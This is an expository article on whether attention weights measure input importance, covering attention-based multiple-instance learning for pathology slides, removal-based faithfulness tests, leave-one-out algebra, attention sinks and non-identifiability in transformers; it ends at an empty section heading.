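# Attention weights as explanations: quantitative tests on sets and transformers, and their limits in medical models

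## Attention weights, sets and measures of importance

Many neural networks summarise their input as a weighted average of its parts, using attention weights that they compute afresh for each input. The weights in each average are non-negative and sum to 1. A part with a larger weight makes up more of the average, which suggests that the weights measure how much each part mattered to the output. Medical software often draws them over an image as a coloured map. Since about 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights measure importance, and they have devised several kinds of test for it.

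In a typical case, a laboratory slices, stains and scans a lymph node from a breast cancer patient, and a model estimates the probability that the cancer has spread there. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes CLAM, a program for such tasks that cuts the tissue into patches of 256 by 256 pixels. The public lymph node slides in the study yielded an average of 41,802 patches each. In training, each slide was labelled as tumour or no tumour, without labels for individual patches. The trained model returns one diagnosis for the whole slide and a heatmap in which high-attention patches are red and low-attention patches are blue. Lu and colleagues presented the heatmaps as a way for clinicians to see how much each region of tissue contributed to the prediction, but warned against treating them as exact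 outlines of tumour.

The approach is still widely used. Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (*SCALE*, 2026) likewise describe the weights as quantifying each patch's contribution. They add that a map of the weights shows where the evidence lies but not which tissue feature mattered.

### Bags, instances and attention pooling

A bag is an unordered set that counts as one data point, and its members are called instances. A slide divided into patches is a bag, with each patch as an instance. A tumour sample measured cell by cell is also a bag, with each cell's molecular profile as an instance. In the drug-activity problems that served as early benchmarks, each bag was a molecule and its instances were the shapes the molecule can take.

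Multiple-instance learning (MIL) is the task of learning to label bags when only the bag labels, and not the instance labels, are available in training. The classical version assumes that every instance $k$ has a hidden label $y_k$, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and that the bag's label is

$$Y = \max_k y_k .$$

A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is, so one tumour patch among 41,802 is enough. A positive label does not identify which instances are positive or how many there are, whereas a negative label means that all of them are negative. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), who tested attention on synthetic bags in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, point out that the rule suits pathology, where only a few patches may hold clinically relevant tissue. It does not suit tasks such as telling two subtypes of lung cancer apart, which is not a search for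 positive patches among negative ones. For such tasks, CLAM computes a separate set of attention weights for each class.

Attention pooling, in the form now standard for MIL, dates from Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*. Most earlier networks combined the instances with a fixed operation, either the maximum or the mean. Ilse and colleagues put a weighted average in its place and let the network learn how to set the weights. Their model, attention-based multiple-instance learning (ABMIL), begins by encoding each instance $x_k$ as a list of numbers, its feature vector:

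$$h_k = f(x_k).$$

A small network then gives each feature vector a score,

$$e_k = w^\top \tanh(V h_k),$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ hold numbers that the model learns in training. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

$$a_k = \frac{\exp(e_k)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)} .$$

Three patches with scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The model next forms the weighted average of the feature vectors, and a classifier $g$ converts this average into the probability that the bag is positive:

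$$z = \sum_k a_k h_k, \qquad \theta = g(z).$$

Gated attention, the variant CLAM uses, multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, which might limit what the scoring network can express.

Training compares only the final probability $\theta$ with the bag's label, so it rewards the model for putting its weight on the right patches only to the extent that this improves the classification. Li and Su (2026) likewise point out in *GCE-MIL* that attention is optimised to classify slides, not to identify the patches that support the diagnosis.

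Ilse and colleagues presented the weights from the start as a way to find key instances, the ones that trigger the bag's label. They wrote that, ideally, the high weights in a positive bag should fall on its positive instances, and the weights could then serve as a "proxy" for instance-level scores. They supported this with example pictures. In one, a bag of 13 handwritten digits counted as positive if it contained a 9, and the model highlighted every 9. In another, the heatmap of a colon tissue image largely matched the cells that annotators had marked as epithelial, the type from which colon cancer arises.

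Their classification results support that reading less strongly. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive bag scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On 100 colon images, attention pooling reached an AUC of 0.968, against 0.940 for a plain mean. On 58 breast cancer images, the plain mean reached 0.796, ordinary attention 0.775 and gated attention 0.799, differences within the margin of error. A plain mean gives every patch the same weight and would produce a blank heatmap, so on some data a model can evidently do about as well with weights that contain no information.

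A heatmap's colours also depend on how the weights are rescaled. In a bag of 40,000 patches the average weight is 0.000025, too small to display directly. Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights so that the smallest on the image became 0 and the largest became 1, while Lu and colleagues converted the underlying scores to percentiles. With either method, some patches on every slide appear bright red, even if the largest weight barely exceeds the smallest. The weights must sum to 1 even on tumour-free slides, which have no key instances. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) reports that an ABMIL model's rescaled heatmaps of tumour-free lymph node slides always contained strongly highlighted regions.

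Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention differently. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or small squares of an image, and a self-attention layer computes a weight for every pair of tokens. For token $i$, the layer compares a "query" vector $q_i$ with a "key" vector $k_j$ from each token $j$, applies softmax to the scaled products $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and uses the resulting weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values". The average feeds into a new vector for token $i$. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and the model stacks many layers. A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads computes 36 million weights for a text of 500 tokens, whereas ABMIL computes one weight per instance. From the second layer on, the vector at each position already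 contains information from other positions, so a weight on the fifth position is not a weight on the fifth word alone. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) observe in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that the weights in both designs are part of the model's own computation. Many other heatmap methods apply a separate procedure after the model has made its prediction.

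### What a heatmap could be right about

A reader may want a heatmap to match the instances that determine the true label, the instances the model used, or the regions an expert would mark, and these can differ. Suppose a lymph node contains a large deposit of tumour and a separate tiny one, and the laboratory put a dot of blue ink on most of the cancerous slides used for training. The model may have learned to detect ink. If it has, a map with red only on the ink dot correctly shows what the model used but misses the tumour. A map with red on both deposits would show what makes the slide positive, but misrepresent how the model reached its answer. A pathologist in a hurry might ring only the large deposit, along with some healthy tissue. A map could match that ring closely and still miss the patches in the tiny deposit, which are sufficient to make the slide positive.

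Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers repeatedly confused two of these questions. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. In practice, plausibility often means agreement with what a human expert would point to. They worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

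Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be faithful to improve users' performance. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, yet none of the maps would reflect what the model had done. The argument also applies to the common practice in pathology of placing attention heatmaps beside pathologists' outlines of tumours. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026), for example, does this for a lung cancer slide. A close match is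 evidence that the heatmap is plausible, but does not establish whether it is faithful.

Innani and colleagues make a similar distinction in pathology between two tests, and a model can pass either one while failing the other. They use "causal validity" for whether changing a highlighted region changes the model's prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation fits established knowledge of tissue.

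Tests that use known instance labels may not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human-provided labels for testing it, because such labels reflect what the model should have done rather than what it did. If attention weights are low on the 9s in a bag of digits, they may be misleading, or they may correctly show that the model relies on something else. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by building data in which the right answer can be predicted only from the important instances, so a model with high accuracy must have used at least some of them.

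Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that the faithfulness of attention needs testing like any other claim, even though attention is built into the model. They objected to dismissing a method after a single counterexample, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Measuring importance by removal

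The most direct way to find out whether a model used part of its input is to take that part away and run the model again. The change in the output is the part's removal importance. For bags, Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, set out the basic versions. Write $F_c(X)$ for the model's output for class $c$ on the bag $X$. The leave-one-out score of instance $x_i$ is the change in output when that instance alone is removed:

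$$\mathrm{LOO}_c(x_i) = F_c(X) - F_c(X \setminus \{x_i\}).$$

A signed importance score for a class is positive if the instance supports the class and negative if the instance counts against it. Attention weights cannot make this distinction because they are never negative, and standard ABMIL gives each instance only one weight, regardless of class. Early and colleagues say that attention can therefore show which instances matter but not what outcome they support.

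The leave-one-out score has a weakness of its own. If a slide contains two equally clear deposits of tumour, removing a patch from one may leave the prediction where it was, and the patch scores near zero even though it is a key instance. The single-instance score avoids this by running the model on a bag that contains only the instance in question:

$$\mathrm{SI}_c(x_i) = F_c(\{x_i\}).$$

This score cannot be negative when the output is a probability, and it does not capture effects that depend on instances occurring together. In an ABMIL model it also bypasses attention, since the softmax of a single score is always 1. Early and colleagues therefore also tried the mean of the two scores, which detects redundant key instances and can still reflect evidence against a class.

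Ordered removal serves a different purpose. It takes a ranking that already exists, from attention weights or from any other saliency measure (a score that ranks the parts of an input by their importance to a prediction), and checks how well the ranking predicts the model's behaviour. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked instances. The tester removes them step by step, up to some limit $L$, and records the curve

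$$p(k) = F_c(X \setminus T_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, L.$$

If the ranking is good, the output for the predicted class drops early and the area under the curve is small. Removal can also start with the least important parts, and a good ranking then keeps the output high for as long as possible. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) describes both versions for the pixels of an image, and studies of pathology slides apply the same idea, called patch flipping, to patches. Early and colleagues compare the result with that of random orderings to check whether the ranking is better than chance.

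Two related measures come from work on text. Let $S$ be the set of parts that an explanation selects. Sufficiency, $F_c(X) - F_c(S)$, is the loss of confidence when the model receives only the selected parts, and lower is better. Comprehensiveness, $F_c(X) - F_c(X \setminus S)$, is the loss when those parts are removed, and higher is better. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average each measure over several sizes of $S$, keeping 5 to 50 per cent of the words for sufficiency and removing 5 to 50 per cent for comprehensiveness.

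### Why deletion is cleaner for sets

All these measures assume that the model's output on the reduced input shows what the missing part contributed. This is often doubtful for text and images, because the reduced input is unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "is" from "This movie is great", an example in *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing the deleted word with a special mask token can be worse. Hase and colleagues imagine a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never occurred in training, so the output depends largely on accidents such as the model's random initial weights.

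Images pose the same problem more starkly, since most image networks need a complete rectangle of pixels and testers have to fill in any part they remove. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified the result as a crossword puzzle. In their wider tests, predictions changed about as fast when squares were removed in random order as when they were removed in the order given by an explanation of the network itself, so the test was no use for distinguishing good explanations from worthless ones. How missing pixels are handled can also change which explanation scores better. In an experiment on handwritten digits in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), one explanation scored better when zeros replaced the missing pixels, and another scored better when the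 predictions came from a second model trained to cope with missing pixels.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed is due to the altered images looking unlike the training images. ResNet-50 classified 76.68 per cent of unaltered test photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent when 90 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced with a constant value. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the useful information remained. The drawback of retraining is that the new network is not the one being explained. Hase and colleagues prefer to include inputs with parts removed in the original training, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six text datasets.

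A MIL model accepts bags of any size, so the tester can remove an instance without retraining the model or substituting other data, as Early and colleagues note. In pathology, removing patches also avoids a problem that Innani and colleagues describe. Painting a block of solid colour over part of a slide introduces an object that does not occur in tissue, which distorts the measurement. Some image transformers also allow parts of the input to be removed, because they treat the image as a set of tokens that each carry their position. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens instead of blacking out pixels, the model usually kept its original prediction or made a reasonable one for what remained.

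A valid bag can still be unlike those a model was trained on. Removing one patch from 41,802 barely changes the bag, but a single-instance score requires a model trained on thousands of patches at a time to classify just one. Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that models tolerate much smaller bags. They trained CLAM on large pieces of surgically removed lung tissue and then applied it to needle biopsies. The average bag in their hospital's slides shrank from 24,714 patches to 820, and the average AUC for telling two lung cancers apart fell from 0.975 to 0.902. Biopsies also contain crushed and poorly differentiated tissue, so bag size may account for only part of that drop. But 820 patches is still far more than one, so single-instance scores and the last steps of a removal curve need more caution than a leave-one-out score does.

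## Why attention weights and removal effects can disagree

For ABMIL with a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra give the exact relation between an instance's attention weight and its leave-one-out score.

### Removing one instance

Suppose the classifier multiplies the pooled feature vector by a list of learned numbers $\beta$ and adds a constant $b$. Each instance then has a prediction score of its own, $s_m = \beta^\top h_m + b$. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the model's output is the weighted mean of these scores:

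$$S = \sum_m a_m s_m .$$

This is the output before the model converts it to a probability, and a positive value favours the positive class. The prediction score $s_m$ is also the single-instance score, because an instance alone in its bag has a weight of 1. It is separate from the attention score $e_m$, which softmax turns into the attention weight.

When instance $m$ leaves the bag, the attention scores of the others stay the same, because ABMIL computes each one from that instance alone. Softmax now divides by a smaller total, so every remaining weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_m)$. The new output is $(S - a_m s_m)/(1-a_m)$, and subtracting it from $S$ gives

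$$\mathrm{LOO}(x_m) = \frac{a_m}{1-a_m}\,(s_m - S).$$

The first factor depends only on the weight and rises with it. The second is the gap between the instance's score and the bag's mean, and it determines the sign of the effect, which the weight alone does not indicate. If an instance's score equals the mean, removing it leaves the average unchanged, so it has no leave-one-out effect even when its weight is high. An instance with a low weight can still have a large effect if its score is far from the mean.

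A bag of four instances shows how far the measures can diverge. Its weighted mean score is $S = 1.3$.

| Instance | Attention weight | Single-instance score | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −4 | −0.94 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.25 |

Instances 1 and 2 have the highest attention weights, instance 3 has the largest leave-one-out effect in absolute value, and instance 4 has the highest single-instance score. Instance 3 lowers the score for the positive class, so removing it raises the output from 1.3 to 2.24. A heatmap of the weights would show instance 3 in a paler shade of the same colour as instances 1 and 2, even though its effect is in the opposite direction.

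How a tester removes an instance also matters. Setting its feature vector to zero while keeping all the weights fixed changes the output by $a_m s_m$ if $b$ is 0. For the four instances the changes are 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.3, and their order by size matches the order of the weights. Attention would therefore fail a deletion test and pass a zeroing test on the same bag. Zeroing has its own weakness, because moving the same amount from every instance's score into the constant $b$ changes the effects of zeroing without changing any prediction. Deletion effects stay the same because they depend only on differences between scores.

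Converting the output to a probability preserves the sign of each effect and the order among effects of the same sign. It also compresses the effects when a slide's probability is close to 0 or 1, so all of that slide's leave-one-out scores can be tiny.

### Redundant instances

The formula also applies to groups. If a group has total weight $A$ and weighted mean score $s_G$, removing it lowers the output by $\frac{A}{1-A}(s_G - S)$. Instances 1 and 2 together have a weight of 0.8 and a mean score of 2, so removing both lowers the output by $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$, from 1.3 to −1.5, which reverses the prediction. Removing only one leaves the output positive, because most of its weight passes to the other, which has the same score. The two separate effects therefore add up to only 0.93.

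The gap widens with the number of duplicates. If 1,000 tumour patches on a slide have identical scores and share 0.9 of the attention equally, each has a weight of 0.0009. Removing one changes the output by about 0.0009 times the difference between the tumour score and the mean. Removing them all changes it by 9 times that difference, which is ten times the sum of the separate effects. A leave-one-out map of this slide would be almost blank over a large tumour, so the attention map would be more useful.

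Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, describe the same situation in text. A film review may contain several favourable passages, and high attention to any one of them could be enough for a favourable classification. When inputs are redundant, a weak correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores is therefore poor evidence against attention as an explanation. Ordered removal handles redundancy better because it eventually removes the duplicates too.

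### Equal behaviour with different weights

Two models can also agree on every possible bag and still have different attention weights. Written out in full, the pooled vector of an ABMIL model is

$$z = \frac{\sum_m \exp(e_m)\,h_m}{\sum_m \exp(e_m)} .$$

We can build a second model that gives each instance a longer feature vector with two parts, $\exp(e_m)\,h_m$ and $\exp(e_m)$. It takes a plain average of each part over the bag, divides the first average by the second, and passes the result to the original classifier. The number of instances cancels in the division, so the second model computes the same $z$.

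In the four-instance bag, the values of $\exp(e_m)$ could be 8, 8, 3 and 1. Multiplying them by the prediction scores gives 16, 16, −12 and 6, with a plain average of 6.5. The plain average of 8, 8, 3 and 1 is 5, so the ratio is $6.5/5 = 1.3$, as before. Without instance 3, the averages are 12.67 and 5.67, and their ratio is 2.24, also as before.

The second model gives every instance in a bag the same weight, so its heatmap is uniform. Yet its leave-one-out scores, single-instance scores and responses to any sequence of deletions are identical to those of the first model. Unequal weights can also produce the same output if both parts of each feature vector are divided by a positive number $r_m$ and the instance's weight is made proportional to $r_m$. The attention weights can therefore put the instances in any order, including the reverse of the original, without changing the model's behaviour.

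The second model is a Deep Sets network, which Haab and colleagues describe as processing each instance separately and then combining the results with a fixed operation such as the mean. The construction proves that a model's behaviour cannot determine its attention weights, but it does not show how often training produces such a model. The classifier would have to learn division, which is unlikely to happen by chance, although accurate models with nearly uniform attention do occur in synthetic tests. A removal test can therefore show that one trained model's weights track its behaviour, but the result may not hold for another model, even one that makes the same predictions.

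### The size and direction of value vectors

In the second model, the information about importance has moved from the weights into the sizes of the feature vectors. Trained transformers do this to some degree as well. The output of an attention head at position $i$ is a sum of weighted vectors,

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j ,$$

where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's final linear step. A token with a large weight and a tiny vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of $a_{ij}\tilde v_j$ instead of the weight alone.

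Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, an early and widely studied text transformer, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put large weights on punctuation and on a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contributed little. For the separator token, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors and the two largely cancelled out. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights showed no such pattern, so the weights alone would not reveal that BERT reduces the contribution of common words.

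Direction matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine weight, length and direction in one measure:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j).$$

The cosine is 1 when the token's vector points the same way as the output and −1 when it points the opposite way. The contributions to an output sum to 1, like attention weights, but they can be negative. In the four-instance bag, the equivalent quantities, $a_m s_m/S$, are 0.62, 0.62, −0.46 and 0.23.

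Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four measures on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by each measure, zeroed the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens in every layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention was the worst guide to which tokens mattered, and contribution weights were the best. Including direction produced the largest improvement. This test suits their measure because zeroing a value vector leaves the attention weights unchanged, and the formula for $c_{ij}$ also treats them as fixed. Deleting the tokens would have redistributed the weights and might have narrowed the lead.

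In Llama-3.1-8B, attention alone explained 45 per cent of the variation in contributions for tokens after the first, and attention multiplied by the cosine explained 83 per cent. For the first token in a text, attention explained only 8 per cent.

### Attention sinks

The first token is a special case because it is often an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines a sink as a token that receives a very large share of attention but contributes little to the meaning or the task. *Unveiling and Controlling Anomalous Attention Distribution in Transformers* (2024) traces sinks to softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to a head. The surplus attention is least disruptive when it goes to a token that hardly affects the head's output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that an extra token added to a language model to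 absorb this surplus took a large share of the attention in the middle layers, while its value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens.

Attention sinks can make an attention map misleading. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention. In four of the models, the sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but contributed only 3 to 16 per cent of the size of the attention output.

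Zhang and colleagues then edited the sinks' key vectors so that they no longer attracted attention. The freed attention went to a text token that already served as a sink. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never on the object in question; afterwards it was on the object in 16 to 72 per cent of images, depending on the model. Although the attention map changed almost completely, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

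Google's Gemma-4 family of models was an exception. Most of its layers let a token attend only to a limited stretch of the input, so the question's tokens often cannot attend to the text sink. Its image sinks have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of their layers, and removing them changed the model's predictions. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a sink with a long value vector can dominate the output at many positions. A reader therefore cannot dismiss a token with suspiciously high attention weight without checking its value vector.

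Even a sink with a small contribution may have a function. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B point slightly away from those of the other tokens. When they shrank these vectors towards zero, the model's predictions steadily worsened. They conclude that the sink cancels the faint, accumulated influence of many irrelevant tokens. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this because they moved attention from one sink to another, so the model still had a working sink.

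The removal formula can also give a very large leave-one-out effect to a sink that contributes nothing to the output. If a bag's output is 1 and one instance has a prediction score of 0 and a weight of 0.8, that instance adds nothing to the weighted sum. Deleting it still raises the output to 5, because its weight passes to the other instances.

Excluding sinks from the analysis does not make attention weights fully reliable. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, in five models from three families, the sink caused most of the mismatch between the highest weights and the geometry of the value vectors, but some mismatch remained after excluding it.

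### Many weightings, one output

A single head can also produce the same output from different weights on the same value vectors. Suppose a head averages three value vectors and the third lies exactly halfway between the first two. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 then give the same average as weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The third token gets the least attention in the first case and the most in the second, but the head passes the same output to the rest of the model.

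Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that such alternatives are the normal case for long inputs. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors $\tilde v_j$, one for each of $n$ tokens, and let $d_v$ be the length of a value vector inside the head. The rank of $T$, its number of independent directions, cannot exceed $d_v$. If $n$ is larger than $d_v + 1$, there are non-zero rows of numbers $r$ that satisfy

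$$r\,T = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j r_j = 0 .$$

Adding a small multiple of $r$ to the attention weights changes neither their sum nor the head's output. Softmax weights are always positive, and they stay positive if the multiple is small enough. In BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so in a text of 500 tokens, one token's weights can change in at least 435 independent directions without changing the head's output. The same algebra applies to a single ABMIL bag with far more patches than feature dimensions.

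Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that cannot affect the output, and called the remainder effective attention. It equals ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens and differs more as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the subtraction removed the peak of attention on the separator token, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found from vector lengths. Effective attention can include negative weights, so it is harder to present as a map of each token's share.

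In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the proof by Brunner and colleagues assumes attention weights can take any values. But a head computes its weights from queries and keys of limited length, which rules out some of the alternative weight matrices. The weights are therefore closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues implied, though still not unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues also designed transformers with shorter keys or longer value vectors, which leave less room for alternatives, and found no loss of performance on text classification.

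Naim and Asher proposed a different projection, which they call efficient attention. Replacing one set of efficient weights with another changed a model's predictions, which supports their claim that this part of attention has a causal role. Efficient weights can be negative, although they argue that the weights never are and so form a proper set of shares. For three tokens with one-dimensional values of −1, 0 and 1 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their projection gives weights of 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

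The non-uniqueness of attention weights does not make them uninformative about a trained model, because the model computes one particular set of weights for each input. But a high weight does not prove that a token mattered, since a different weight could have produced exactly the same result.

### Mixing between layers and attention rollout

Each layer of a transformer also mixes information from different tokens, so an attention weight in a later layer corresponds less closely to a single word. Brunner and colleagues used gradients, which measure how sensitive one quantity is to small changes in another, to estimate how much each input token contributed to each position in BERT. A token's median contribution to its own position fell from 30.6 per cent after the first layer to 10.7 per cent after the last of the 12. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30 per cent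 of positions. A simple learned transformation could still identify 93 per cent of the original tokens from the final layer.

Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention matrices of all heads in layer $l$ to obtain a matrix $W_l$, and then compute

$$\hat A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A_L \hat A_{L-1} \cdots \hat A_1 .$$

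The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, through which each layer adds a position's old vector to the new one. Multiplying the matrices sums the contributions of all routes from an input token to a final position. If the final position puts 0.3 of its adjusted weight on an intermediate position, and that position puts 0.4 on an input token, the route adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the token's total.

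The method makes strong assumptions. It treats half of every vector as coming from the residual connection and half from attention, gives all heads equal importance, and ignores the feed-forward networks between the attention layers. It also assumes that each weight is the proportion of information passed on, regardless of the size and direction of value vectors, so it counts sinks as major sources. The result is never negative and is the same for every class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) uses gradients to produce a separate map for each class, but these maps also leave out negative contributions.

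Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the predicted probability of the right answer. The rank correlation between raw attention and these removal scores was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last, where rollout reached 0.71. On a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, they compared both measures with gradients instead, and rollout raised the last-layer correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13. Rollout can evidently correct for mixing in a small model trained on a simple grammatical task, but these results give little reason to rely on it elsewhere.

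### Attention against gradients and perturbations

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares attention with gradient-based explanations and LIME by deriving exact or approximate formulas for all three on the same text classifier, which has one attention layer, several heads and a linear output. Gradient-based explanations use the gradient of the output with respect to each token. LIME replaces random sets of words with an unknown-word token, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model that assigns each word a coefficient.

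For one head, the gradient with respect to the embedding $x_t$ of token $t$ (the vector that represents it at the input) is

$$\nabla_{x_t} F = a_t\, W_v^\top \beta \;+\; \frac{a_t\,(s_t - S)}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_k^\top q ,$$

where $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, $q$ is the query, $d$ is the length of the query and $\beta$ is the linear output layer. The first term describes how a change in the token alters its value vector, and the second how it alters the token's attention weight. The second term contains $a_t(s_t - S)$, the removal formula without its denominator. For an instance with a small weight, the two expressions are nearly equal. For one with a weight of 0.95, the effect of deletion is 20 times as large, because a gradient describes only small changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) makes a related argument about layer-wise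 relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network to the inputs. Its linear approximation of softmax can miss the large effect of removing an input entirely.

LIME's coefficient for a word that occurs once in a long document is approximately

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\bigl(a_t s_t - a'_t s'_t\bigr),$$

where $a'_t$ and $s'_t$ are the weight and score that the unknown-word token would have in the same position. This resembles the effect of zeroing more than that of deletion. The theorem assumes that the document fills only a small part of a long padded input, so replacing one word hardly changes the weights of the others. The coefficient is close to zero when the word and its replacement have similar weighted scores, so the result depends on the choice of replacement.

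Both formulas include the output layer, which attention weights leave out. If the output layer gives a word a score of zero, the word adds nothing to the prediction, whatever its attention weight. In an example from sentiment analysis, all the methods marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and one of the gradient methods showed that it counted against a positive verdict. Only attention ranked "popular" first. Attention explanations also depended on whether the researchers took the average or the maximum over the heads.

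Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbations give more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their proofs cover one layer without the non-linear steps of a full transformer, and their LIME result requires long documents in which no word dominates by repetition. Extra layers would also mix information between tokens, so this simple model is relatively favourable to using attention weights as explanations.

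### When the rankings agree

Attention weights and removal effects need not disagree in these ways. According to Cunningham and Muça Cirone, an analyst who uses attention weights alone in a transformer assumes that all value vectors have about the same length and point in the direction of the output. Under these conditions, a token's weight equals its contribution. The corresponding condition in ABMIL is that all instances have similar prediction scores of the same sign, so that $a_m s_m$ follows the order of the weights.

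The condition for deletion is slightly different, because every leave-one-out effect would be zero if all the scores were identical. Since $a_m/(1-a_m)$ rises with the weight, the order by weight matches the order by leave-one-out effect when all scores are about equally far from the mean, or when the weights vary much more than those distances do. For example, a bag might have two key instances with scores of 3 and weights of 0.30 and 0.20, and five background instances with scores of 0 and weights of 0.10 each. The output is 1.5. The leave-one-out effects are 0.64 and 0.38 for the key instances and −0.17 for each background instance, in the same order as the weights. None of the scores is negative, and there are too few duplicates to hide the key instances.

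Some real models come fairly close to these conditions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, a vector's length was typically 0.78 to 1.22 times the average for its head. For tokens other than punctuation and special markers, length had almost no correlation with weight. Differences in length alone would therefore seldom reverse the order of two ordinary words with very different weights, but differences in direction still could.

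Training also gives some reason to expect agreement. With the standard loss for classification, the pressure on an instance's attention score is proportional to

$$(Y - \theta)\,a_m\,(s_m - S),$$

where $Y$ is the bag's true label and $\theta$ is the predicted probability. When the model underestimates a positive bag, training raises the attention scores of instances with above-average prediction scores and lowers the others. Tumour patches occur only in positive bags, so they tend to gain weight. But the pressure fades as $\theta$ approaches $Y$. If the feature vectors and the classifier come to separate the bags well on their own, the weights can stop changing before they single out the important instances.

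For ABMIL with a linear classifier, one run of the model on a slide gives every $a_m$ and $s_m$. The formula then gives the exact, signed leave-one-out effect of each of the 41,802 patches with almost no further computation, so there is no need to assume that the conditions hold.

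## Altering attention weights in trained models

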